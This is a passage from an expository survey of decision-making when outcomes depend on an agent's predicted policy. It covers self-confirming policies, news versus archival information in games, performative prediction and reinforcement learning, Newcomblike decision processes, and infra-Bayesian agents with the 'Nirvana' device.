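A central bank can get stuck in the same way when it chooses average inflation and observes how unemployment and inflation move together. After many years it knows this relationship, the Phillips curve, very well. But it still can't tell how unemployment would respond to a change in its policy, because the public's expectations might then shift the whole curve. One bank may believe that its higher inflation is keeping unemployment down when unemployment would have been the same anyway. Another may hold inflation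 at zero because it wrongly believes that no such trade-off exists. Both would see data that fit their beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues see no easy solution, since large experiments with an economy are expensive and small ones may not reveal what a large change would do.

They prove that if one self-confirming policy reveals more about the true model than another, it also has a higher payoff. An agent who follows the more revealing policy can work out the other policy's payoff, and she still prefers her own.

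The gambler's only problem is that she lacks evidence about black. She interprets the results she does see correctly, because she remembers which colour she bet on and the chance of drawing a green ball doesn't depend on how often she bets on green. When there is a predictor, trying the other action isn't enough to fill such a gap, because the action's payoff depends on how likely the agent was to take it.

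### News and archives

*News and Archival Information in Games* (Spiegler, 2018) separates two kinds of information a player may have. *News* is about the current situation, such as a signal about the state. *Archival information* is about how variables, including people's actions, were correlated in the past. A journalist who hears of a corporate scandal has news, and one who looks up how companies acted in earlier scandals has archival information. In the entry problem, the consultant's report is news, but the firm would need an archive of old reports to learn that such reports are right 80% of the time.

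According to Spiegler, standard game theory treats news and archival information very differently. Harsanyi's types can describe almost any gap in a player's news, including gaps in what players know about each other's news, but they contain no archival information. Game theorists instead make assumptions about archives when they choose a solution concept. Using Nash equilibrium means assuming that every player has the complete archive. Other concepts, which have players work out what a rational opponent might do in a single game, leave archives out altogether. Spiegler therefore gives each type both a signal and a list of the variables whose joint statistics the player can look up.

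This difference matters because the archive records what players did, so its contents change if their strategies change. In Harsanyi's model, chance draws the news from a distribution that no player's strategy affects.

Spiegler's first example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players always have the same kind of archive, which is complete with some probability. A complete archive also shows what kind of archive earlier players had. With an incomplete archive, a player can see which pairs of actions people chose and what people in his own role did with each kind of archive, but not how an opponent's action related to the archives.

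Suppose each player is paired with someone who has the same kind of archive, and players with a complete archive defect while players with a partial one cooperate. The record then contains only pairs of cooperators and pairs of defectors. A player with a partial archive concludes that cooperating leads the other player to cooperate, which is worth 3, and that defecting leads the other player to defect, which is worth 1. He cooperates, and his game adds another pair of cooperators to the record. A player with a complete archive can see that the pattern comes from the difference in archives. Among players with the same kind of archive, the opponent's action doesn't vary with one's own, so he defects.

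A player with the partial archive makes the same calculation as a smoker who has read the cancer statistics but can't see who has the gene. He mistakes a correlation produced by a common cause for an effect of his own action. Because of this mistake, both players get 3 instead of 1, but either could get 4 by defecting while the other cooperates. They can't learn this from the record, because every past defector met another defector.

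The result depends on the strong assumption that Spiegler's players know only what the archive shows about the game, and fill gaps in that knowledge by assuming there are no correlations beyond those they have direct evidence for. Anyone who knew that the two players move at the same time would defect. The example also has two other equilibria. In one, everybody defects. In the other, players with the partial archive cooperate with probability 1/(3 − 2α), where α is the chance that the archive is partial.

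### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Their framework maps each forecasting model to the distribution of data that using it would produce.

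- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit the data it produces any better. Somebody who retrained it on those data would get the same model back.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected error when each model faces the data it would itself produce.

A stable model resembles a ratifiable policy because it is the best model given the evidence that using it produces. An optimal model resembles the ex ante optimal policy.

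The main example is a biased coin. Each person has a feature *x*, which is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts an outcome with probability 1/2 + θ*x*. The true probability is 1/2 + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the real difference between the two kinds of people and ε is how strongly the forecast fulfils itself. Suppose μ = ε = 0.2.

If the bank uses a model θ, the model that best fits the resulting data is μ + εθ = 0.2 + 0.2θ. A bank that starts with θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the only stable model. But the expected squared error of a model on the data it produces is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

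| Model θ | Forecast when *x* = +1 | True frequency under that model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates, forecasting 83.3% for something that happens 76.7% of the time. But the exaggerated forecast also makes outcomes more predictable, which improves the model's performance more than the exaggeration harms it. A bank that retrained the optimal model would correct the exaggeration and end up back at 0.25. An agent can therefore predict its own effects accurately without getting a good result. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors whose forecasts are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes they influence, and separately examines whether such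 predictors are valuable.

In the coin example, each round of retraining brings the model five times closer to 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. They also show that it can fail to converge without any one of these conditions. With an error function of suitable shape, the gap between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to how strongly the data respond, so a bank that barely affects its customers loses little by retraining.

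Retraining does worst when a small change in policy can abruptly change the evidence. Suppose a forecaster must name a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the number is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. No stable model exists, because every forecast produces an outcome that a different forecast would have predicted better. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4.

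### Stable mixtures

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that the forecaster can still achieve a kind of stability by randomising among several models. If it retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one, and the first outcome is 1, its later forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. If it then picks one of these forecasts at random each time, about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and hardly any fixed forecast would do better on that mixture.

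The general result uses *no-regret* algorithms, which are learning methods whose average loss over many rounds comes to be no worse than that of the best single choice in hindsight. This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even when each round's data respond to the learner's latest model. A learner that picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced is therefore approximately stable, however people respond to the models. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when the response is only slightly too strong to guarantee that retraining converges.

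A stable mixture also exists for the firm with the scheming rival, even though no single policy fits the evidence it produces. Each day the firm tosses a coin to choose between two policies. Both enter almost always, but the first stays out 1% of the time when the report is "strong", and the second does so when it is "weak". The rival reads the chosen policy and makes every report false on days when the firm uses the first policy and true on days when it uses the second. Over many days the report is right half the time and therefore uninformative, so according to those data no policy would earn more than the 2.0 from always entering. The mixture earns 1.94, and shrinking the 1% can bring this arbitrarily close to 2.0.

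This works only if the rival responds to the policy the firm has chosen that day. A rival who can see only the firm's overall probabilities will see that the firm enters equally often after either report, and will leave the consultant alone. The report is then right 80% of the time, and the firm should trust it. Farina and Perdomo assume that people respond to the policy chosen each time. In their example, a school authority switches between models for predicting who will drop out, and students react to the forecast made about them.

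### When rewards depend on the policy

The forecasters so far had to fit a model to data, whereas Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners, which choose actions and try to earn more reward. In an ordinary *Markov decision process*, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the agent's policy π. The process consists of sets of states and actions, a rule T(*s*, *a*, π) for the next state, a rule R(*s*, *a*, *s′*, π) for the reward, and a discount factor for later rewards. Both rules must specify what would happen even for actions that π never takes.

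Their version of Newcomb's problem has only one state. The opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and taking the other box as well adds 5.

Bell and colleagues' second example is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his policy and decided where to go. In their version, Death can't foresee the result of a random choice, and goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. Surviving is worth 10.

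| Problem | Meaning of *p* | Expected reward of each action | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Chance of taking one box | One box 10*p*, both boxes 10*p* + 5 | 5 + 5*p* |
| Death in Damascus | Chance of fleeing to Aleppo | Fleeing 10(1 − *p*), staying 10*p* | 20*p*(1 − *p*) |

A man who is sure to go to one city dies there. His best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives him an even chance of surviving and has an expected value of 5. In a Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here every optimal policy randomises.

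The coin toss is also ratifiable, because fleeing and staying are equally good for a man who tosses a fair coin. No other policy is ratifiable. If he were more likely to flee, Death would be more likely to go to Aleppo, and the man would rather stay. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the ratifiable policy of always taking both boxes is worth only 5, half as much as the best policy.

### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

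Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate how much each action is worth in each state and adjust that estimate a little towards the reward after every try. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small fraction ε of the time when it explores. A *softmax* learner gives each action a probability proportional to e^(estimate/temperature). It chooses almost at random at a high temperature, and concentrates on the action with the highest estimate as the temperature falls.

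Suppose such a learner starts by taking one box 90% of the time. Its estimates move towards 9 for taking one box and 14 for taking both, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both estimates fall, but the estimate for taking both boxes stays 5 higher. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5. It estimated the gap between the two actions correctly at every stage, but it never measured how its policy affected the payoffs of both.

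The same thing happens in many other problems. Suppose a learner's policy approaches some limit, its estimates become accurate for that limit, and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate almost all the time. If the limit used an action that was worse than another, the better action would eventually have the higher estimate, and the learner would move away from the limit. Bell and colleagues therefore prove that the limit must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. The proof covers common methods such as Q-learning if they explore forever and the environment responds continuously to the policy. It also covers learners that use a neural network, if the network's estimates become accurate.

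A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist. For each policy, they consider the actions that are best given that policy, and the set of all policies that use only those actions. The theorem guarantees that at least one policy belongs to its own set. The result doesn't apply to the scheming rival, because it switches abruptly from false reports to true ones. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be common in practice, because even somebody with an agent's source code may have to estimate its action probabilities by running it many times, and such estimates change smoothly with the policy.

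A ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best one. In another of their examples, the first of two actions always yields 1 more than the second, but both lose 100(*p* − 1/2)², where *p* is the probability of taking the first. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and yields about 0.5 on average. The only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which yields −24. If a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, it must converge to this ratifiable policy.

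There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays a game against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, and so is always choosing B. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is ratifiable too, but its expected payoff is only 2/3. An agent that chooses A less than a third of the time finds that B has the higher expected payoff, so it learns to move towards always choosing B, even though always choosing A would give it 2 instead of 1.

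A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The actions it still takes must yield equal rewards, but it may be wrong about the others. Bell and colleagues call such policies *weakly ratifiable*, and every policy that doesn't randomise qualifies, including always taking one box. Suppose a learner tried both boxes only in an early period, when it usually took both and got 5. If it later switches to one box, gets 10 and never explores again, it will keep taking one box. Like the gambler, it has a false belief that it never tests, since taking both boxes would now yield 15. The gambler loses by not testing hers, but this learner would do worse if it discovered the truth, because it would go back to taking both boxes and end up with 5. Stopping exploration early doesn't help every learner, because the 50.5% policy in the other example isn't even weakly ratifiable.

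### Learners that never settle

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues examine this using proofs, simulations and conjectures. Each problem in the table has exactly one ratifiable policy.

| Problem | Ratifiable policy | Its value | Best possible value | Do learners reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | 5 | Proved: an ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot |
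| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo two times in three | 6.67 | 6.67 | Simulated: softmax learners usually do if they cool slowly |
| Repellor Problem | Each of three actions equally often | 2.03 | 2.03 | Proved: slow-cooling softmax learners almost surely never do |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each of three actions equally often | −3 | 0 | Conjectured: slow-cooling softmax learners never do |

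An ε-greedy learner fails in Damascus because it never gives both cities equal probability. It favours one city until Death's visits lower that city's estimated value, then switches to the other. Over the years it may spend half its time in each, but this doesn't protect it, because Death responds to its current policy and always knows which city it favours. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 per round, instead of the 5 that equal probabilities would give.

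In *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of nothing. Fleeing is therefore worth 10 − 5*p* and staying is worth 10*p*, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. This version makes it easier to tell whether a learner has found the right mixture or is still choosing at random because its temperature is high. Bell and colleagues lowered the temperature as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of rounds so far, and varied α. They ran the learner 20,000 times for most values of α and 510,000 times for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55, where the results showed a kink.

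A run counted as successful if, after 5,000 rounds, the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more. This threshold separates the mixed policy, under which Aleppo is worth 6.67, from always going to Aleppo, which makes it worth 5. Learners that cooled slowly succeeded reliably. A learner that cools too fast can get stuck in Aleppo because it stops trying Damascus and so never discovers that it has become safe.

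The *Repellor Problem* is an artificial construction that defeats even slow cooling. Write π₁, π₂ and π₃ for the probabilities of the three actions. The expected reward of action *i* is

πᵢ₊₁ + 4 × 13³ × πᵢ × (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4),

where action 1 follows action 3, and the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. Near the even mixture, the second term is largest for whichever action the agent already takes most often. The learner therefore takes that action even more often and moves away from the even mixture. Further out only the first term remains, and it rewards an action according to how often the agent takes the next one. An agent that mostly takes action 1 is then drawn to action 3, and from there to action 2. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the learner explores for ever and becomes increasingly sensitive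 to small differences between its estimates. The even mixture is also the best policy, and outside the central region no policy is worth more than 1/3.

*Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors* is a simpler game. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. An agent that always plays rock always draws and gets 0, the best possible value. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action with probability 1/3, and its value of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 is the lowest of any policy.

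Bell and colleagues could not prove that softmax learners fail to converge in this game. Their evidence is five runs with a temperature of 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of rounds played. They also ran an ε-greedy learner five times with ε = 0.01. It favoured each action in turn for longer and longer periods, so they conjectured that even the overall share of each action never settles. Failing to settle helps the agent in this game. While an ε-greedy learner favours one action, it loses only about 0.09 per round, compared with 3 per round for a learner that reached the ratifiable policy. In Damascus, however, a learner that favours one action for long periods loses almost everything.

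They also prove a limit on such learners' long-run behavior when there is a single state and exploration fades away. If the share of the time the learner takes each action settles, then all the actions it keeps taking a positive share of the time must be equally good *for an agent that takes them every time*. In the Damascus problem, both cities meet this condition, because each is worth nothing to a man who always goes there. The learner can therefore end up dividing its time between the two cities, even though always going to either one is as bad as any available policy.

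### Learning the value of a whole policy

These failures come from recording rewards by action, but a learner could record them by policy instead. In Newcomb's problem, it might take one box every day for a month and both boxes every day for the next, then compare the average rewards of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work showing that such learners eventually choose the best of the policies they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. This is difficult because the number of policies grows quickly with the number of states, and each trial has to last long enough to show how the environment responds.

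Researchers in performative reinforcement learning study the same problem under a different name. The field began with *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, which extended the idea of a stable model to policies. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment that results from using it, so it is much the same as a ratifiable policy. Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to changes in the policy.

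The newer methods aim at the optimal policy by estimating how the environment's response changes with the policy. In the small version of Newcomb's problem, raising *p* slightly has two effects. The agent takes one box more often, which lowers its expected reward at a rate of 5, and the predictor fills the opaque box more often, which raises it at a rate of 10. An ordinary learner measures only the first effect, but the net rate is +5, so the agent should raise *p*.

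*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes the second effect in a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly shifts the action probabilities in the direction that increases the expected reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the total effect by comparing the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time.

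The proof needs three conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, the agent must visit every state often enough, and the objective must include a bonus for randomising that outweighs the environment's response. The first condition excludes the scheming rival and the demon who poisons the wine. Because of the third, the guarantee best suits environments that respond mildly, such as recommendation system users who gradually change their habits. The bonus also changes the goal, since the policy that is best with a large bonus may not be best without it.

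Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks instead whether stable mixtures still exist when the agent acts many times in a row. The answer depends on the kind of stability. A mixture is *locally stable* if, to a first approximation, no small change to the agent's behaviour would help in the environments the mixture produces. Mandal gives an algorithm that always approaches local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. A mixture is *globally stable* if no other policy would do better in those environments, and in some cases no such mixture exists.

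A small case of Mandal's counterexample has two stages, and at each one the agent takes action 1 or action 2. In one world action 1 is always safe and action 2 is always fatal, and in the other world the reverse is true. The environment puts the agent in whichever world its policy is less likely to survive. Suppose the agent switches between two policies that both choose almost evenly at each stage, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. It then faces each world half the time and survives both stages about one time in four.

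Changing the agent's action at only one stage wouldn't help, because either action is safe half the time. But an agent that took action 1 at both stages would survive in one of the two worlds, or half the time overall. The mixture is therefore locally but not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no other mixture is globally stable either. Testing a plan one action at a time was reliable for an agent with perfect recall and fixed chance probabilities. Here, though, the policy depends only on the current stage, so at the second stage the agent doesn't use the fact that it has just survived action 1.

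If the agent's policy can change the transition probabilities only within a narrow range, a second algorithm comes close to global stability, and the gap is smaller when the range is narrower. Mandal also shows that a learner with too few trial runs can't avoid a gap of this kind. But a stable mixture of either sort need not be good. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more under every policy the agent might draw, so the only stable mixture always takes both boxes.

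## Can worst-case reasoning over many environments stand in for dependence on policy?

Learners that record rewards by action do badly against a predictor because they treat the environment as fixed when it responds to their policy. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have been developing an alternative theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, since 2020. Its agent considers many environments, none of which depends on its policy, and plans for the worst of them. If it considers the right ones, it chooses as though it had modeled the predictor.

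### Hypotheses that leave things open

An *environment* here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the actions and observations so far. These probabilities can depend on what the agent has done but not on what it would do. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of environments and a prior probability for each, and updates those probabilities as it observes more. This works well if the true environment is on the list, but otherwise the learner can become very confident of something false.

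In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy argued that a predictor makes such a gap unavoidable. If the agent could model the predictor completely, it could work out the forecast and do the opposite. So the agent's list can't include a full description of anything that can predict the agent. Kosoy sees dealing with predictors as a special case of dealing with a world too complicated to describe.

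An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. Kosoy gives the example of a world that produces an endless string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is zero. The set then contains every environment with this property, whatever the other bits do, whereas a Bayesian would have to give probabilities to the other bits as well. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, but gives no probabilities to the environments within a hypothesis. It values a policy π at

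V(π) = Σ P(*H*) × min E(payoff | *e*, π),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *H* and the minimum is over the environments *e* in *H*.

An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* illustrates the rule. One slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round for reasons the agent doesn't know. The agent plays the second machine because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. It does this even if the first machine has been paying more, because past rounds give it no information about the next one. A Bayesian agent would need a prior over the two ranges, and some priors would lead it to play the first machine.

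The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and it still averages over the hypotheses in the usual way.

### One environment for each forecast

Kosoy and Appel encode a predictor as a hypothesis containing one environment for each policy the predictor might forecast. They add the rule that an agent who visibly acts against the forecast goes to *Nirvana* and receives infinite reward. Newcomb's problem then needs two environments. In the first, the predictor has forecast that the agent will take one box, and the opaque box contains the million. In the second, it has forecast that the agent will take both boxes, and the opaque box is empty.

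| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. The contents are fixed in each environment, so neither environment depends on the agent's policy. The dependence comes from taking the minimum over the environments, because a false forecast leads to infinite reward and so is never the worst case. Without Nirvana, a pessimist would take both boxes, since one box might contain nothing and the two together contain at least $1,000.

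Kosoy points out that nothing the agent sees can contradict its belief in infinite reward. The predictor is always right, so the agent never gets to Nirvana.

Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies, because the construction doesn't work if the agent can randomise. An agent that tossed a coin in Newcomb's problem would have an even chance of contradicting either forecast, so even its worst-case expected reward would be infinite. An agent that needs randomness has to get it from its environment.

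The same method gives the ex ante optimal policy in XOR blackmail. One environment sends letters as if the homeowner would pay, and the other as if she would refuse. If her policy is to pay, she contradicts the second environment whenever the letter comes, so her worst case is the first, with an expected loss of $10,990. Refusing contradicts the first environment instead, which makes the second her worst case. The expected loss there is only $10,000, so she refuses.

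Worst-case reasoning also works for the firm with the scheming rival, where no policy fits the evidence it produces. Both reports have a positive probability in every environment, so whenever the forecast differs from the firm's policy, the firm has some chance of contradicting it. The worst cases are therefore the true values of the four policies (−4.0, −4.0, 2.0 and 0), and the firm always enters. The firm can choose this policy without first working out how reliable the report is.

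### Updating with a record of the other branches

Counterfactual mugging is harder because the agent decides after learning that the coin landed tails. The agent could simply update each environment on "tails" and then look for the worst one.

| Response to tails | Forecast: would pay | Forecast: would refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | Infinite | −$100 |
| Refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

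It would refuse, even though the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. Kosoy told AXRP that this example shows why worst-case planning needs a different way of updating.

Kosoy and Appel's method keeps two extra numbers for each environment. The scale λ records how likely the environment made the observation, and the offset *b* records the expected payoff from the branches that the observation ruled out. An action's value in an environment is λ times its expected payoff after the observation, plus *b*.

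If the forecast was that the agent would pay, λ is 0.5 and *b* is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. If the forecast was that it would refuse, *b* is zero and refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

With only one environment, the offset would be the same for every action and could be ignored. It matters here because paying and refusing have different worst cases, each with its own offset. Kosoy and Appel prove that agents who update this way never disagree with their earlier plans. But to calculate the offset, an agent has to know what it would have done in branches that didn't happen, and real agents seldom know their own policies that well.

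### A false forecast that nobody can expose

The simple construction fails in transparent Newcomb if a perfect predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box. The construction then has one environment for each of the four policies, and the agent reaches Nirvana only if it acts against the forecast for what it actually sees.

| Policy | True payoff | Worst case in the simple construction |
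|---|---|---|
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | $0 | $0 |

The problem is clearest in the first row. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that this agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. The large box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as forecast. The agent would prove the predictor wrong by taking one box if it saw the million, but the false forecast keeps the large box empty. The agent therefore expects only $1,000 and has no reason to prefer this policy to always taking both boxes.

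*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025) works through both this version and one in which the predictor forecasts the agent's response to an *empty* box. The second version causes no problem. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the large one is empty, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent then shows the prediction was wrong by taking only one. The best policy, taking one box if the large one is empty and both if it is full, is therefore still valued correctly at $1,001,000.

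The answer depends on whether the agent is trying to prevent a situation or bring it about. Taking only an empty box makes a bad situation slightly worse, but an agent that would do this never faces an empty box. If a false forecast leads to an empty box anyway, the agent can show the error by taking only that box. Leaving $1,000 beside a full box makes a good situation slightly worse, but the agent's willingness to do so makes that situation possible. In this case, a false forecast prevents the agent from ever seeing the full box, so the agent can't show that the forecast was wrong.

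### An infinitesimal chance of contradiction

The difficulty disappears if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it fills the large box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that would take one box on seeing the million then contradicts that forecast with probability at least ε. Because a contradiction has infinite value, the expected value is also infinite for any ε above zero, so the false forecast can't be the worst case. But if ε is exactly zero, the value of the environment with the false forecast drops from infinity to $1,000.

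Kosoy and Appel prevent this fall by marking some contradictions as possible even though their probability is zero. They give these contradictions an infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. An infinitesimal chance of infinite reward still counts as infinite. In the first two rows of the table, every false forecast that leaves the box empty then has infinite value, so both worst cases rise to $1,000,000. The other two rows don't change, and the worst case for each of the four policies now equals its true payoff.

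With this repair, an agent that is certain how the environment responds to policies makes the same choices as an updateless agent. One restriction is that changes to the policy in the distant future must have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor fills the box may depend on whether the agent will take one box for the next 100 rounds, but not on whether it will do so forever. Without this restriction, there might be no best policy.

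### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three classes of problem, each of which includes the one before it.

| Class | What the outcome may depend on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actions the agent takes | The entry problem with the honest consultant |
| Pseudocausal | Also the agent's policy, if the agent has some chance of exposing any false forecast | Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb with a fallible predictor |
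| Acausal | The agent's policy in any way | Transparent Newcomb with a perfect forecast of the response to a full box |

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the agent has an even chance of hearing "tails", and can then show whether Omega predicted its behavior correctly. XOR blackmail is pseudocausal because the letter has some chance of arriving under either forecast. Ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent the first two classes, but the third also needs infinitesimal weights.

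*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a slightly looser test for pseudocausality. A problem passes if it has an optimal policy π\* such that any policy whose every possible history is consistent with π\* is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb fails if the predictor perfectly forecasts the agent's response to a full box. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large one empty and leaves with $1,000. The optimal policy takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, so it is consistent with everything that can happen to the two-boxer. Always taking both boxes is still not optimal, because it earns $999,000 less.

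Kosoy suggested on the AXRP podcast that pseudocausality could test whether a decision problem is fair. On this view, an agent shouldn't lose money because of what it would do in a situation that has no chance of happening. Another argument, from learning, is that an agent should normally discard a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis ruled out, but an updateless agent in an acausal problem may have to keep acting on that hypothesis.

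The argument explains why the infra-Bayesian agent fails here, but it doesn't show that the problem is unfair. An agent that tried each of the four policies for a month would find that two of them earn a million dollars a day.

### What a learner can be sure of

The 2025 formulation replaces infinite reward with missing probability. Losses range from 0 to 1, where 0 is the best possible outcome. If the agent acts against the forecast, that branch stops, and the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so contradicting the forecast counts as the best possible outcome instead of an infinitely good one.

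In XOR blackmail, if a $1,000,000 loss counts as 1, a homeowner who would pay has an expected loss of 0.01099 when the forecast is correct. If she is forecast to refuse, she loses nothing 99% of the time, and the other 1% drops out of the calculation because paying contradicts the forecast. Her worst case is therefore 0.01099, compared with 0.01 for a homeowner who refuses, so she should still refuse.

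A finite bonus is weaker than an infinite one, which matters when errors are rare. If the predictor in transparent Newcomb fills the box by mistake with probability ε, a single round isn't enough to make the agent take one box when it sees the million. In the worst case, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. Its expected loss is then the same whether it would take one full box or both, because the rare occasion when it sees the million adds nothing to the loss in either case.

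Repetition breaks the tie if ε is greater than zero. An agent that would take one box gets a new chance in every round to contradict a false forecast, and the probability that it has not yet done so after *n* rounds is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. If ε is 1%, its worst average loss over 100 rounds is about 0.37, compared with 0.99 for an agent that always takes both boxes. Over longer periods, the one-box agent's loss approaches the best possible value.

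*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves this kind of convergence for every pseudocausal problem. As the agent gives more weight to later rounds, the loss of the best infra-Bayesian policy approaches that of the ex ante optimal policy. In repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent must learn to take one box if it has the right hypothesis and does nearly as well as that hypothesis allows. By contrast, if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

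The theorem describes what a successful learner would do but doesn't provide a practical method for becoming one. The hypothesis must also be in the agent's prior from the start. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the current guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners in general "pretty weak", but considers it plausible that infra-Bayesianism brings better ones closer.

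### Is Nirvana an artificial device?

Critics object that Nirvana only restates the modeller's assumptions. The modeller decides which combinations of forecast and action are impossible and gives them infinite reward so that a worst-case reasoner ignores them, when it would be simpler to delete them. In Newcomb's problem, the result is the same as for an EDT agent that assigns zero probability to a false forecast. Critics see Nirvana's failure in transparent Newcomb as further evidence that it merely enforces a consistency condition and doesn't explain why one should take one box.

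Part of this objection is easy to answer. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that crosses out false forecasts and then follows EDT refuses to pay, even if Omega is always right. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because of the way it updates, and Nirvana alone wouldn't be enough to make it pay.

Kosoy conceded to AXRP that infinite reward began as an "ad hoc" idea, but said that a better explanation had since emerged. If an event is impossible, the set of environments in which it happens is empty. The agent assigns value by taking a minimum over a set of environments, and the minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the theory already assigns infinite reward to an impossible event.

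Kosoy and Appel later found the same thing when translating between two kinds of hypothesis. A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole history of the world, including what the agent does, as an outsider might. A *first-person* hypothesis describes what will happen to the agent under each policy it could choose. To translate a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one, one takes each policy in turn and updates on the supposition that the agent follows it. Histories in which the agent acts differently then become contradictions, and the update gives them infinite value, or the highest possible value if payoffs have an upper limit, so nobody has to add Nirvana by hand.

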